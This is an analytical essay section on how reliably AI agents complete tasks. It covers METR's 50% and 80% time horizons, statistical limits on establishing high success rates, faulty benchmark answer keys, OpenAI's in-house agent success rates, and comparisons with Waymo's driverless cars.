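The gap varies in METR's published figures. The o3 and GPT-5 figures below are METR's original estimates, which tdo (2025) collected in *tdko's Shortform* when GPT-5 came out. The GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6 figures are METR's estimates from February 2026. The last column gives the slope that would produce each ratio.

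| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Slope b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 37 seconds | 5.7 | 0.55 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 3.9 | 0.70 |
| o3 | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.6 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (first estimate) | 14.5 hours | 63 minutes | 14 | 0.37 |

The table is weak evidence that agents are becoming less dependable as they become able to do longer tasks. The last four rows alone suggest such a decline, but GPT-4 already had a higher ratio than GPT-5. The main remaining evidence is Opus 4.6, and there are two reasons to distrust its ratio.

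METR's curve-fitting software penalized large coefficients, a common technique called regularization, and on 3 March 2026 METR corrected an error in the penalty. Too strong a penalty flattens the curve, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% horizon when most of the agent's results are successes. Two days later, Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gave the model's 50% horizon as about 12 hours, down from 14.5. The ratio of 14 between the 50% and 80% horizons is therefore out of date and was probably too high.

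The 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 is also uncertain. Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At the usual fivefold ratio, the early 80% horizon of 63 minutes would imply a 50% horizon of about 5.3 hours, at the bottom of that interval. The 80% horizon is uncertain too. The usual ratio is therefore just about compatible with the results, and one model with such a wide interval is weak evidence against a shared slope.

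### What a 50 percent success rate consists of

A 50% horizon could mean that a model has an even chance of completing each task of that length, or that it always completes half of them and always fails the rest. METR says the actual pattern is in between. METR looked at tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon at the time. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

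GPT-5 had a pass^6 of about 33 percent on these tasks and a pass@6 of about 67 percent. If it had had a 50 percent chance of success on every task, its pass^6 would have been 1.6 percent and its pass@6 over 98 percent. Six runs can't establish that an agent never fails, because an agent that succeeds on a task 90 percent of the time will succeed in all six runs more than half the time. In regular use, GPT-5 would probably fail occasionally on some of the tasks it solved in all six runs.

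An operator who knows which tasks belong to which third can rely on a model for some tasks much longer than its horizon. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, but it could do some two-hour tasks dependably. A team that gave it the same few kinds of work every week could find those tasks by testing. The horizon is a better guide for a team that gives the model new kinds of work and can't tell in advance whether the next task is one it always fails.

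The 80% horizon depends on an agent's average success at each task length, while pass^k also depends on how consistently the agent solves each task. Suppose GPT-5 had an average success rate of 50 percent on the two-hour tasks with mixed results, and a developer changed it so that it always solved half of those tasks and never solved the other half. Its average success on all two-hour tasks would stay at 50 percent, but its pass^6 would rise from a third to a half. If the developer did the same at every length, neither the 50% nor the 80% horizon would change. Raising the threshold from 50 to 80 percent selects tasks on which the agent's average success is higher, but it doesn't measure how consistently the agent solves each one.

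Requiring repeated success also shortens the horizon by a different amount. If all tasks of the same length were equally difficult for an agent, it would have a 50 percent chance of four successes in a row only at the length where it succeeded in 84 percent of single runs. On a logistic curve with a fivefold gap between the 50 and 80 percent horizons, that would shorten the horizon by a factor of nearly seven. The factor in Merlet Echavarría's analysis is much smaller, at 2.3 to 2.4, because repeated runs of a task tend to have the same outcome.

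Differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length also help to explain why the 80% horizon is so much shorter than the 50% horizon. The agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours might have an 80% horizon of 2 hours for a task picked at random. If the log-odds of success on tasks of any one length vary with a standard deviation of 2, its 80% horizon for a task of typical difficulty would be about 3.7 hours. The horizon is shorter for the random task because that task might be unusually hard. METR's logistic fit averages over the tasks of each length, so it gives the 80% horizon for a random task. This is the safer figure for an operator with no other information, but it understates the agent's capability on a typical task.

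### Few tasks at the long end

The number of long tasks limits how well METR can measure the best agents. In the January 2026 collection, 31 of the 228 tasks were at least eight hours long, up from 14. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and used estimates for the others.

As a rough calculation, suppose an agent completes about half of 31 long tasks and either always or never solves each one, so repeated runs add no information. The 95 percent margin of error on its success rate is then about 18 percentage points. Near the middle of a logistic curve with a fivefold gap between the 50 and 80 percent horizons, the success rate falls by about 15 points each time the task length doubles. The horizon could therefore be wrong by a factor of about 2.3 in either direction. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was similar, from 170 to 729 minutes around an estimate of 320. With the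 older set of tasks, the top of the interval was more than four times the estimate.

The uncertainty grows quickly once an agent can do most of the long tasks, because few failures remain to locate where the curve falls, so the interval for Opus 4.6 stretched to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time. The November tasks raise that limit. In the meantime, the trend was hard to follow, as Cotra's forecasts show. In January 2026 she predicted a 50% horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, but in March, after the estimate for Opus 4.6, she called her forecasts much too conservative. The longest horizon in November was 27 hours, close to her original prediction, although METR measured it with different tasks.

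When there are few tasks of a given length, one skill can also have a large influence on the horizon. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had no successes on tasks of two to four hours, a range in which METR had only six samples. Most came from cybersecurity contests, in which competitors break into practice systems. The essay suggests that Anthropic may have been cautious about training the model in these skills because they are dangerous. It concludes that a developer could raise a model's horizon by training it on such contests. METR has since added many tasks, which should make this harder, but a horizon always depends on the mix of tasks near that length.

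The 80% horizon is less affected than the 50% horizon by the shortage of long tasks, even if it adds little information about how agents differ. If an agent's 50% horizon is 12 hours and its 80% horizon is one-fifth as long, the 80% horizon is 2.4 hours, a length for which METR has more tasks and more human completion times.

In 2025, o3 and GPT-5 had 80% horizons of 20 and 25 minutes. Both were in the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, where a small improvement in an agent can greatly lengthen its horizon. Nguyen and Fithian estimate that going from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the best current models have 80% horizons of about five hours, those horizons are now above this stretch. Their 99% horizons are still within it, since the logistic curve gives an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours a 99%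 horizon of about 8 minutes.

None of this undermines the finding that agents are improving quickly. Nguyen and Fithian plotted each agent's estimated ability instead of its horizon, rescaled to fit METR's chart, and the two sets of points were almost identical. METR's chart therefore seems to track ability well, even where the number of minutes assigned to a given ability is doubtful. Nguyen and Fithian add that this could change with longer tasks, since difficulty might rise much faster or more slowly beyond 30 hours than below.

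### Errors in the human times

METR's curve treats the length of each task as known exactly, although that length usually comes from a few people and sometimes from a guess. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (29 November 2026) recalculated the horizons with this uncertainty included, which made their confidence intervals 14 percent wider. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

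Larger errors are possible if the human times are all wrong in the same direction. People work at very different speeds, and METR might have hired workers who were all unusually fast or all unusually slow. ErnestScribbler found that a shared error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so an estimated horizon of 10 hours could really be anything from about 4 to 23 hours. METR believes its times are probably too long for experts in their own jobs, because the people it hires, whom it compares to new employees or freelancers, start without any knowledge of the project.

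Leaving out failed attempts has the opposite effect. Someone who gives up after six hours would have needed more than six hours, but only the people who finished count towards the length of the task, so hard tasks look shorter than they are. Accounting for the failures raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

An error that multiplies every human time by the same factor doesn't affect comparisons between horizons. If all the tasks really take humans twice as long as METR recorded, every agent's horizon doubles at both 50 and 80 percent, but the ratio between the thresholds and the doubling time stay the same. The trend can therefore be reliable even if the horizons in hours are wrong, but an operator deciding whether to leave an agent alone with a four-hour job needs the number of hours to be right.

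Random errors in recorded task length affect the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon. Tasks with the same recorded length then differ in true length, which blurs the relation between length and success and flattens the curve. The effect is probably modest. If the recorded times were typically wrong by a factor of two in either direction, a true ratio of about 4.5 would appear as 5. The error grows at higher thresholds, and the 50% horizon would appear to be about 207 times as long as the 99% horizon when the correct figure was about 150.

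METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias and has asked METR for the data to do so. More skilled people would finish a given task sooner, so long tasks would look too short relative to short ones. The newest agents' horizons depend most on the long tasks, so they would be underestimated by more than older agents' horizons, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the one METR reports.

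## How many nines a test can establish

To tell whether an agent succeeds 99 or 99.9 percent of the time, analysts have to give it many tasks and count its failures, because an estimate from a fitted curve depends on which curve they pick. Each extra nine requires ten times as many tasks.

### The rule of three

Suppose an agent fails a share p of independent trials. Its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after n clean trials, a tester sets this chance to 5 percent:

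(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. At any higher failure rate, the agent would have had less than a 5 percent chance of no failures in n trials. The table shows how many trials it takes to establish a success rate, including when the tester allows one or two failures.

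| Success rate | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure | Trials with two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 99.9% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 99.99% | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

The tester has to choose a column before the test starts. If they plan 300 trials but add more whenever the agent fails, the agent gets extra chances to pass and the bound no longer holds.

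An agent has to be much better than the standard to pass dependably. One that succeeds 99.5 percent of the time meets a 99 percent standard but has only a 22 percent chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. An agent that succeeds 99.9 percent of the time has a 74 percent chance, or a 92 percent chance of passing if the tester runs 470 trials and allows one failure.

Drug safety specialists use the same rule when a trial finds no case of a suspected side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that 3/n is an upper limit, not an estimate, so it can make an unseen side effect look more common than it is. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that researchers who found no harm should ask how thoroughly they looked for it. The same applies to agent tests, since τ-bench's grading program misses some policy violations. Even 3,000 clean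 trials would be no evidence that an agent always asks customers to confirm a return.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, applied this calculation to driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so showing that driverless cars are no more deadly would take about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. (Waymo's driverless cars have since covered about that distance, but mostly as a working taxi service.)

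Measuring a failure rate takes far longer than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the cars' death rate to within 20 percent would require observing 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or about 400 years. Injuries are easier to study because they are about 70 times as common as deaths. A little under 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do.

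Some agent failures are common, and others are rare but severe. A few thousand trials can show that an agent seldom gets a refund wrong, but showing that it deletes a customer database less than once in a million jobs would take three million trials without a deletion. Testing also has to start over when the developer replaces the model, because the new one may fail in different places.

Finding 3,000 different short tasks and a correct answer for each is much harder than paying for the runs. At the 61 cents per conversation that Yao and colleagues paid, 3,000 trials would cost about $1,800 and 30,000 about $18,000.

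### Why repeated runs count for less

A tester with only 40 one-minute tasks could run each one 25 times to reach 1,000 trials. If all 1,000 succeeded, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 0.3 percent. That bound applies to the average over those 40 tasks, provided the runs are independent, but the failure rate on other tasks of the same kind could be much higher.

Suppose an agent always fails on 2 percent of one-minute tasks and always succeeds on the rest. A random set of 40 tasks has a 45 percent chance of including none that the agent fails, and then every run succeeds no matter how often the tester repeats the tasks. The sample size for estimating the failure rate on new tasks is therefore the number of tasks, 40. If all 40 succeed, the one-sided 95 percent upper confidence bound on that rate is about 7 percent.

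METR's collection has 228 tasks, which Nguyen and Fithian count as 79 families of related tasks. METR runs each task six times. The next table shows what success rate the test would establish for an agent that succeeded in every run.

| Independent unit | Number | Success rate established |
|---|---|---|
| Run | 1,368 | 99.8% |
| Task | 228 | 98.7% |
| Task family | 79 | 96.3% |

The last row is probably too cautious, because tasks in a family are similar but not identical. The first row is much too generous. If any two runs of a task have correlation ρ, then k runs give as much information about the average success rate as k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent trials. If ρ is 0.5, six runs are equivalent to 1.7 independent trials, and no number of runs is equivalent to more than two. Nguyen and Fithian therefore give less weight to tasks with many runs.

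Ordinary question-and-answer tests have the same problem when several questions share a passage or topic. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that accounting for this grouping can more than triple a score's standard error. A test with three times the standard error is only as informative as one with a ninth as many independent questions.

### Looking where failures are likely

Failures that cluster on a few inputs are easy to miss, but once testers find a cluster, they can use it to measure the failure rate with less testing. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) took simple arithmetic word problems and generated about 100,000 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. About 82 percent of one model's failures on a problem about juggling balls came from versions containing the fraction 2/7. Asked for two-sevenths of 84, the model repeatedly answered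 12 instead of 24. A test without that fraction would have missed most of the failures on this problem.

At a success rate of 99.999 percent, random sampling would take about 10 million answers to estimate the failure rate with a standard error of a tenth of its value. Kim and colleagues choose versions at random only at first. They record which names and numbers appear in the failures, draw those more often in the next round, and correct for the uneven sampling. If the test includes a version 50 times as often as random sampling would, each failure on it counts as one-fiftieth of a failure.

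In the best case, this cut the number of answers needed by a factor of 156. It also separated two models that both scored above 99.9 percent on another problem. One failed 0.061 percent of the time and the other 0.025 percent, so the first failed 2.4 times as often. These rates are for the most common answer among 16 attempts, which removes many random errors and leaves the systematic ones, so a single attempt would probably fail more often.

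An airline could test an agent in a similar way by generating refund requests with different fares, dates and ticket types. It would need a program to calculate the correct refund for each request, and the test would miss failures caused by anything the tester didn't think to vary. For example, an agent that mishandles customers who change their minds would still pass if every simulated customer stuck to one request.

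### Errors in the answer keys

If 2 percent of a test's answer keys are wrong, an agent that does everything correctly scores about 98 percent, and an agent that scores 100 percent must have made some mistakes. A perfect agent would almost certainly fail the 300-trial test for a 99 percent success rate, because about six of the keys would be wrong. Even one wrong key in 1,000 is too many for a test of 99.9 percent reliability. A perfect agent would then have a 5 percent chance of passing all 3,000 trials, each on a different task, compared with 74 percent if one key in 10,000 were wrong.

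Existing tests are much less accurate than that. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked samples from fifteen older benchmarks on which models had stopped improving. They gave each question to several models and inspected it by hand if any model's answer differed from the answer key. Of 300 school mathematics questions from the GSM8K benchmark, they removed 26 as badly written and corrected the answer to one more. They probably missed some errors, because the models could all agree with a wrong key.

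Developers had tended to blame the last few percent of failures on faulty questions, and on most of the benchmarks, faulty questions did cause more than half of the failures. But the cleaned benchmarks also exposed real failures, and on most of these benchmarks, no model got everything right. For example, several leading models of January 2025 read a sentence about someone who stirred coffee with a pen and said that the pen, not the coffee, got full of ink.

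Coding tests can reject correct work even when the answer key is correct. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) describes tests that require an exact error message the task description never mentions. A programmer who fixes the fault but words the message slightly differently fails the test. An agent would fail for the same reason, probably in nearly every trial, and its failures would look like a consistent weakness.

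In τ-bench, 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known problems, according to Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)*. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists the kinds of fault, including answer keys with the wrong passenger details, answer keys that require the agent to cancel a flight when the policy forbids it, and tasks set on dates that have already passed.

Each of the two pages gives results for 13 agents. Success rates range from 21 to 59 percent on all 50 tasks, with an average of 44 percent, and from 32 to 83 percent on the 26 sound tasks, with an average of 62 percent. If both pages use the same runs, the agents passed about a quarter of their trials on the 24 faulty tasks.

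Removing the faulty tasks raised agents' measured success but not their average outcome consistency, which is 0.52 on both sets. Agents probably failed many of the faulty tasks every time, which counts as consistent. The average predictability score rises from 0.53 to 0.67, partly because agents that were confident and right are no longer marked wrong.

Removing faulty tasks also makes the test smaller. If an agent succeeded in every trial of the 26 remaining tasks, the result would establish only that its success rate on new tasks of the same kind is at least about 89 percent.

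### The argument over a 99 percent horizon

METR gives several reasons for not publishing a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and harder to time people on reliably. The estimate would also be more sensitive to broken tasks and to choices of method. METR adds that the 50% and 80% horizons have followed similar trends, so it expects the 99% horizon to do the same.

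The practical reasons are strong. METR estimates that it would need about 300 diverse tasks in each band of task length, which matches the rule of three for a 99% success rate. At that rate, one broken task in 100 would also use up the entire allowance for failures. The argument from trends is weaker. Both published horizons come from the same two-parameter curve for each agent, so their similarity is weak evidence about the untested part of the curve. Even if the 99% horizon follows the same trend, that doesn't show how long it is now.

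Some critics want METR to test for 99.9 percent success using large numbers of very short tasks. They compare agents to self-driving cars, in which each component works well but the whole system still fails too often. They argue that research is a long chain of tasks, each depending on earlier results, so even rare failures add up.

One objection is that research tolerates failure better than driving does. Researchers can run many experiments in isolation, stop the ones that go wrong and build on the few that succeed. This works when a failed experiment is easy to recognise, but less well when an agent has to combine several discoveries and an unnoticed error in the first one spoils the rest.

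The other objection is the shortage of tasks. METR doesn't have thousands of different one-minute tasks, and an agent run repeatedly on a few dozen would probably get a perfect score just because none of them happened to be one it fails. Timing people on 3,000 new tasks would be affordable, since four one-minute attempts at each add up to 200 hours. Writing the tasks and checking the answers would take much longer. A program could generate thousands of tasks from a few templates, but they would have little variety.

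A 99.9 percent success rate on one-minute tasks would be useful to a company with many one-minute jobs. It would be much weaker evidence about hour-long work, where an agent has to keep track of what it has already done and an early mistake can spoil the result.

### What people achieve on the same tasks

People would also fail a 99% test on most of METR's tasks. A logistic curve fitted to the results of the people METR hired gives a 50% horizon of 98 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 8 minutes, and their 99% horizon would be less than two seconds. On the same curve, their success rate is 93% on one-minute tasks and 22% on 16-hour tasks.

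That last figure is an extrapolation, and careful people would surely do better. But it shows why a 99% horizon of a few minutes doesn't make an agent worse than a person. Similarly, few people hit the right key more than 99.9% of the time, so a typist's 99.9% horizon might be a single keystroke, or about a fifth of a second. Typists still produce clean documents because they notice and correct their errors.

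An alternative to a fixed threshold is to define an agent's horizon as the task length at which its success curve crosses the human one. The agent is more reliable than people on shorter tasks and less reliable on longer ones. If the agent's curve has the parameters a and b and the human curve has a_h and b_h, the two cross at

t = 2^((a − a_h)/(b − b_h)) minutes

GPT-5 and people have the same success rate, only about 36 percent, on tasks that take about four and a half hours. GPT-5's 50% horizon is 2.3 hours. The point where the success rates match is useful for comparing an agent with human workers, but a long horizon of this kind doesn't mean the agent can work unattended.

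In data up to late 2025, the human-relative horizon doubled every 1.9 months and the 50% horizon doubled every 7 months. They differ because the denominator in the human-relative formula approaches zero as an agent's slope b approaches the human slope b_h, so a small improvement in the agent produces a very large increase in its horizon.

Claude Opus 4.5 had a slope within about 0.02 of the human slope, which gave it a horizon of 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. Nobody should take this number literally. It does suggest that the model was at least as reliable as the people in METR's data on tasks of every length in the collection, though those people may not have had enough incentive to do their best.

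If better-motivated people would complete half of the 16-hour tasks instead of 22 percent, the horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 falls from 444 billion minutes to 35.9 minutes. The horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max falls from 440 minutes to 39.4 minutes, which puts it ahead of Claude. The agents' results are the same in both calculations, so the human-relative horizon can't be a dependable measure until someone collects better data on how people perform.

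Testers could hire experts in each field and tell them to keep testing their work until they are very confident it is right. Agents would get the same instructions. If the experts still failed a task, the testers could check whether the task was faulty, and repeat this until careful experts succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. A 95 percent score for an agent would then mean much more than it does on the current tasks.

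For a company considering an agent, the relevant human baseline is its own staff. If they get one refund in 200 wrong, the agent would need to handle about 600 different cases without an error to show that it is no worse.

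## Records from systems in use

A busy service receives 3,000 varied tasks in normal use, while a tester struggles to find that many. Its records also include situations that no test designer would have thought of. However, nobody controls which tasks arrive, and people step in when they see an agent going wrong, so a success rate from these records is harder to interpret than one from a benchmark.

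### Research tasks at OpenAI

In 2026 OpenAI published two reports on how its researchers use coding agents: *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* on 6 September and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* on 18 November. The November report estimates how often agents completed researchers' tasks without human intervention. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent.

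Success rates varied widely by kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for inference and serving (running a finished model for its users). A team that delegated both kinds of work would learn little from the average success rate.

The other 75 percent of inference tasks include some that an agent completed after a person helped, although Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, writes that agents failed them. According to OpenAI's September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had involved at least one human intervention.

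When a researcher intervenes in a run, the record can't show whether the agent would have succeeded alone. The researcher may have rescued a failing run, or may only have saved the agent some time. Suppose agents complete 35 of 100 tasks alone and another 35 with help. Without help, they would have completed between 35 and 70. The published rate is the bottom of that range, so it may understate what agents can do unattended. Benchmarks avoid this problem because nobody helps the agent.

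### Who judges the work and who delegates it

In its September report, OpenAI used an AI agent, which it calls an agentic classifier, to judge whether tasks succeeded. The analysis included only tasks for which the classifier could determine the true outcome. OpenAI sorted tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need, whereas METR times people on most of its tasks. The charts omitted any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. OpenAI updated the method for the November comparison.

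Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes can change a success rate substantially. If a fifth of tasks had uncertain outcomes and agents succeeded on 46 percent of the rest, the success rate on all tasks could be anywhere from 37 to 57 percent. The true figure depends on why the outcomes were uncertain. Researchers may abandon a session when the agent is making no progress, which would leave no clear result, and excluding such sessions would make the published rate too high.

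Classifier errors matter little when agents fail about half the time, but they matter a great deal at high success rates. Suppose the classifier misjudges 10 percent of successes and 10 percent of failures. A true success rate of 45 percent would appear as 46 percent, but a true rate of 87.5 percent would appear as 80 percent. Agents that succeed 99 and 99.9 percent of the time would score 89.2 and 89.9 percent. These scores could not be used as measures of high reliability, however many sessions the classifier judged.

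Researchers also choose what to delegate, and OpenAI warns that changes in their choices may explain part of the rise since March. An agent's average can rise this way even if its success rates stay at the levels above, 79 percent for monitoring and 25 percent for inference code. If monitoring grew from a tenth of its tasks to four-tenths, and the rest were inference code, the average would rise from 30 to 47 percent. The September report lists monitoring among the uses of agents that had grown notably since January, so some effect of this kind is likely. But it also says that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which would tend to lower the average. Comparing tasks of similar length removes only part of this uncertainty, because they can still be of very different kinds.

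The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude supplied some of the ratings. Anthropic's percentage is a share of all the work, while OpenAI's is a share of the tasks someone chose to delegate. If a company's agents finish 46 percent of delegated tasks but its staff delegate only half their work, the agents finish 23 percent of the total. Comparing the two figures therefore can't show whose agents are more dependable.

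OpenAI's researchers heavily use agents that fail this often. In October the median researcher's daily use was worth $2,400 at list prices, and agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have traded 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. But interviewees criticised the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". Agents with a low success rate can evidently still be valuable to experts who can throw away their bad work.

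### Turning the records into a horizon

The two bands of task length allow a rough estimate of OpenAI's in-house horizons, using METR's logistic curve drawn through two points, with each band placed at its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours). The estimated 50% horizon rose from 51 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon hardly grew, from 13 minutes to 16 minutes.

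If this is right, the 50% and 80% horizons have followed different trends in OpenAI's own work, although they have followed similar trends on METR's benchmark. But the 80% horizons are very uncertain because they lie far outside the range of the data. October's success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks was 35%. If it had been 33%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, and if it had been 37%, a little under 10 minutes. The 50% horizon would stay between 2.1 and 2.3 hours in both cases.

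Naam compared in-house figures with forecasts in November 2026. He puts one benchmark-based horizon, 26.7 hours at 80% success, at 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply in-house 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted.

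For Google, Naam draws on the company's model card for Gemini 4 Argon. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety and security report on the same model, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though some parts of the work are becoming automated while people remain involved. This fits a short in-house horizon but only weakly supports a figure of 9 minutes, since many things besides agents' failures can slow research.

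### Why benchmarks give much longer horizons

To allow for differences between models, Naam's main comparison uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. That score gives an estimate of the horizon the model would have on METR's tasks. At 80 percent success, the estimates for the companies' models are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. If the in-house horizons are again about 12 and 9 minutes, the benchmark-based ones are between six and seven hours.

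The ratios of 133 and 177 are larger mainly because they use the leading model of 1 September instead of a matched one. They also depend on an extrapolation that was probably too high. The longest horizon that Kinniment and colleagues measured implies about 5.4 hours at 80 percent success. That is 27 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, so the ratio of 33 is more believable than 133. Naam compares the in-house figures with *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, and gets ratios of 111 and 114.

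METR's longest 50% horizon is 27 hours, about 12 times the 2.2 hours that OpenAI's success rates imply. At 80%, the same rough method gives a ratio of about 20. Benchmarks therefore seem to overstate the length of tasks that agents can complete in practice, and to overstate it more at the 80% threshold.

Naam's explanation is that benchmarks favour tasks with a clear result that a program can score, while real work is messier. Critics have offered other explanations, and he discusses three of their objections in an addendum to his essay.

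ECI may be a poor way to match models to horizons, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. At METR's current rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, a model's ECI score would have to be off by about 18 months of progress to account for the full factor of 33. An error of six months is more plausible, and would account for a factor of about three.

Critics also suggest that Anthropic may be far ahead. This could explain why OpenAI and Google fall short of forecasts for the best models, but it does not affect the ratio of 33, which compares OpenAI's models with their own benchmark scores. Naam used little Anthropic data because Anthropic has published less detail about its internal use. METR assessed Anthropic's progress in November, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

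The remaining objection is that researchers sometimes ask for things nobody could do, such as making a flawed idea work. Testers try to remove impossible tasks from benchmarks, but these tasks stay in the records of real work and count against the agent. The next table repeats the estimate from OpenAI's success rates, assuming that some share of the tasks was impossible. Its horizons are for the possible tasks only.

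| Share of tasks that were impossible | 80% horizon, March | 80% horizon, October |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 10% | 15 minutes | 26 minutes |
| 20% | 19 minutes | 44 minutes |

So impossible tasks could hide much of the agents' improvement. If one task in five was impossible, the 80% horizon more than doubled between March and October, whereas it barely changed if every task was possible. But impossible tasks can't explain a factor of 33. Agents would have succeeded on 80 percent of the possible four-to-eight-hour tasks only if 56 percent of all tasks of that length were impossible.

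Researchers' choices about which jobs to delegate may also make in-house horizons look short. A researcher can often do a ten-minute job in the time it takes to explain it, so the short jobs that reach an agent may be unusually awkward. The two sets of human times may also not be comparable, because the people METR hires are new to each project. If they take five times as long as OpenAI's researchers would, the ratio of 33 falls to less than 7.

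Several errors of this size could together account for most of Naam's gap, so his comparison is weak evidence that agents are less capable than benchmarks suggest. It is much stronger evidence that an operator can't use a benchmark's 80% horizon to predict the length of job an agent will complete 80% of the time at a particular company.

### The march of nines

Developers of driverless cars have more experience than anyone else in raising an AI system's success rate from impressive to dependable. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's AI team, called this work a "march of nines" in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. A demonstration that works 90 percent of the time has reached only the first nine. Karpathy's central claim, quoted in the Hacker News discussion *It will take a decade to work through the issues with agents*, was that "every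 single nine is the same amount of work." He estimated that Tesla had got through two or three nines in about five years.

In symbols, if each nine takes an amount of work w, the failure rate after total work W is

failure rate = 10^(−W/w)

The failure rate falls exponentially as work accumulates. Each nine took Tesla 20 to 30 months, equivalent to halving the failure rate every six to nine months. At that pace, going from a demonstration that works 90 percent of the time to 99.999 percent reliability would take another seven to ten years. The number of trials needed grows faster, because each additional nine takes ten times as many to confirm.

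This is one engineer's recollection. Karpathy was unsure whether the number was two or three, and gave no failure counts. Google is more pessimistic, warning that the next increment may cost a hundred times as much. The work needed for each nine probably depends on what causes the remaining failures. A single repair can add a nine if one fault causes most of them, but if each failure comes from a different rare situation, every repair removes a smaller share and each nine takes more work.

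Agents' results offer a partial test. If METR's horizons double every 3.6 months and its logistic curve keeps its shape, the odds of failure on a task of fixed length fall tenfold about every 14 months. OpenAI's success rates give nearly the same pace. On two-to-four-hour tasks, the odds that an agent would not finish unaided fell from 3.3 to 1 in March to 1.2 to 1 in October, a rate of decline that would amount to tenfold in about 15 months. For four-to-eight-hour tasks it would take about 13 months. (Odds are a better guide than failure rates here, because a failure rate near 100 percent has to fall slowly at first.)

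Both results are compatible with a steady march, but neither tests Karpathy's claim properly. The claim is about what happens after the first nine, which OpenAI's agents had not reached on tasks of these lengths. It is also about work, while the calculations measure time. If a developer doubles its spending and the next nine still takes 14 months, that nine has cost twice as much as the last. A proper test would need a long series of success rates above 90 percent and a record of the effort behind each improvement.

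### Waymo's average and the freeway closures

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has the best record of any AI system that works without a person at the controls. The company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). In Karpathy's terms, Waymo is about three-quarters of a nine safer than people.

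Unlike OpenAI's record, Waymo's has a clear denominator, the number of miles, and a standard of comparison, human drivers on similar roads. An injury is also much easier to recognise than a failed research task. But the analysis is Waymo's own and measures only one kind of failure.

On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from freeways. Several had driven into a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said that no collisions or injuries resulted, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. A week later its cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

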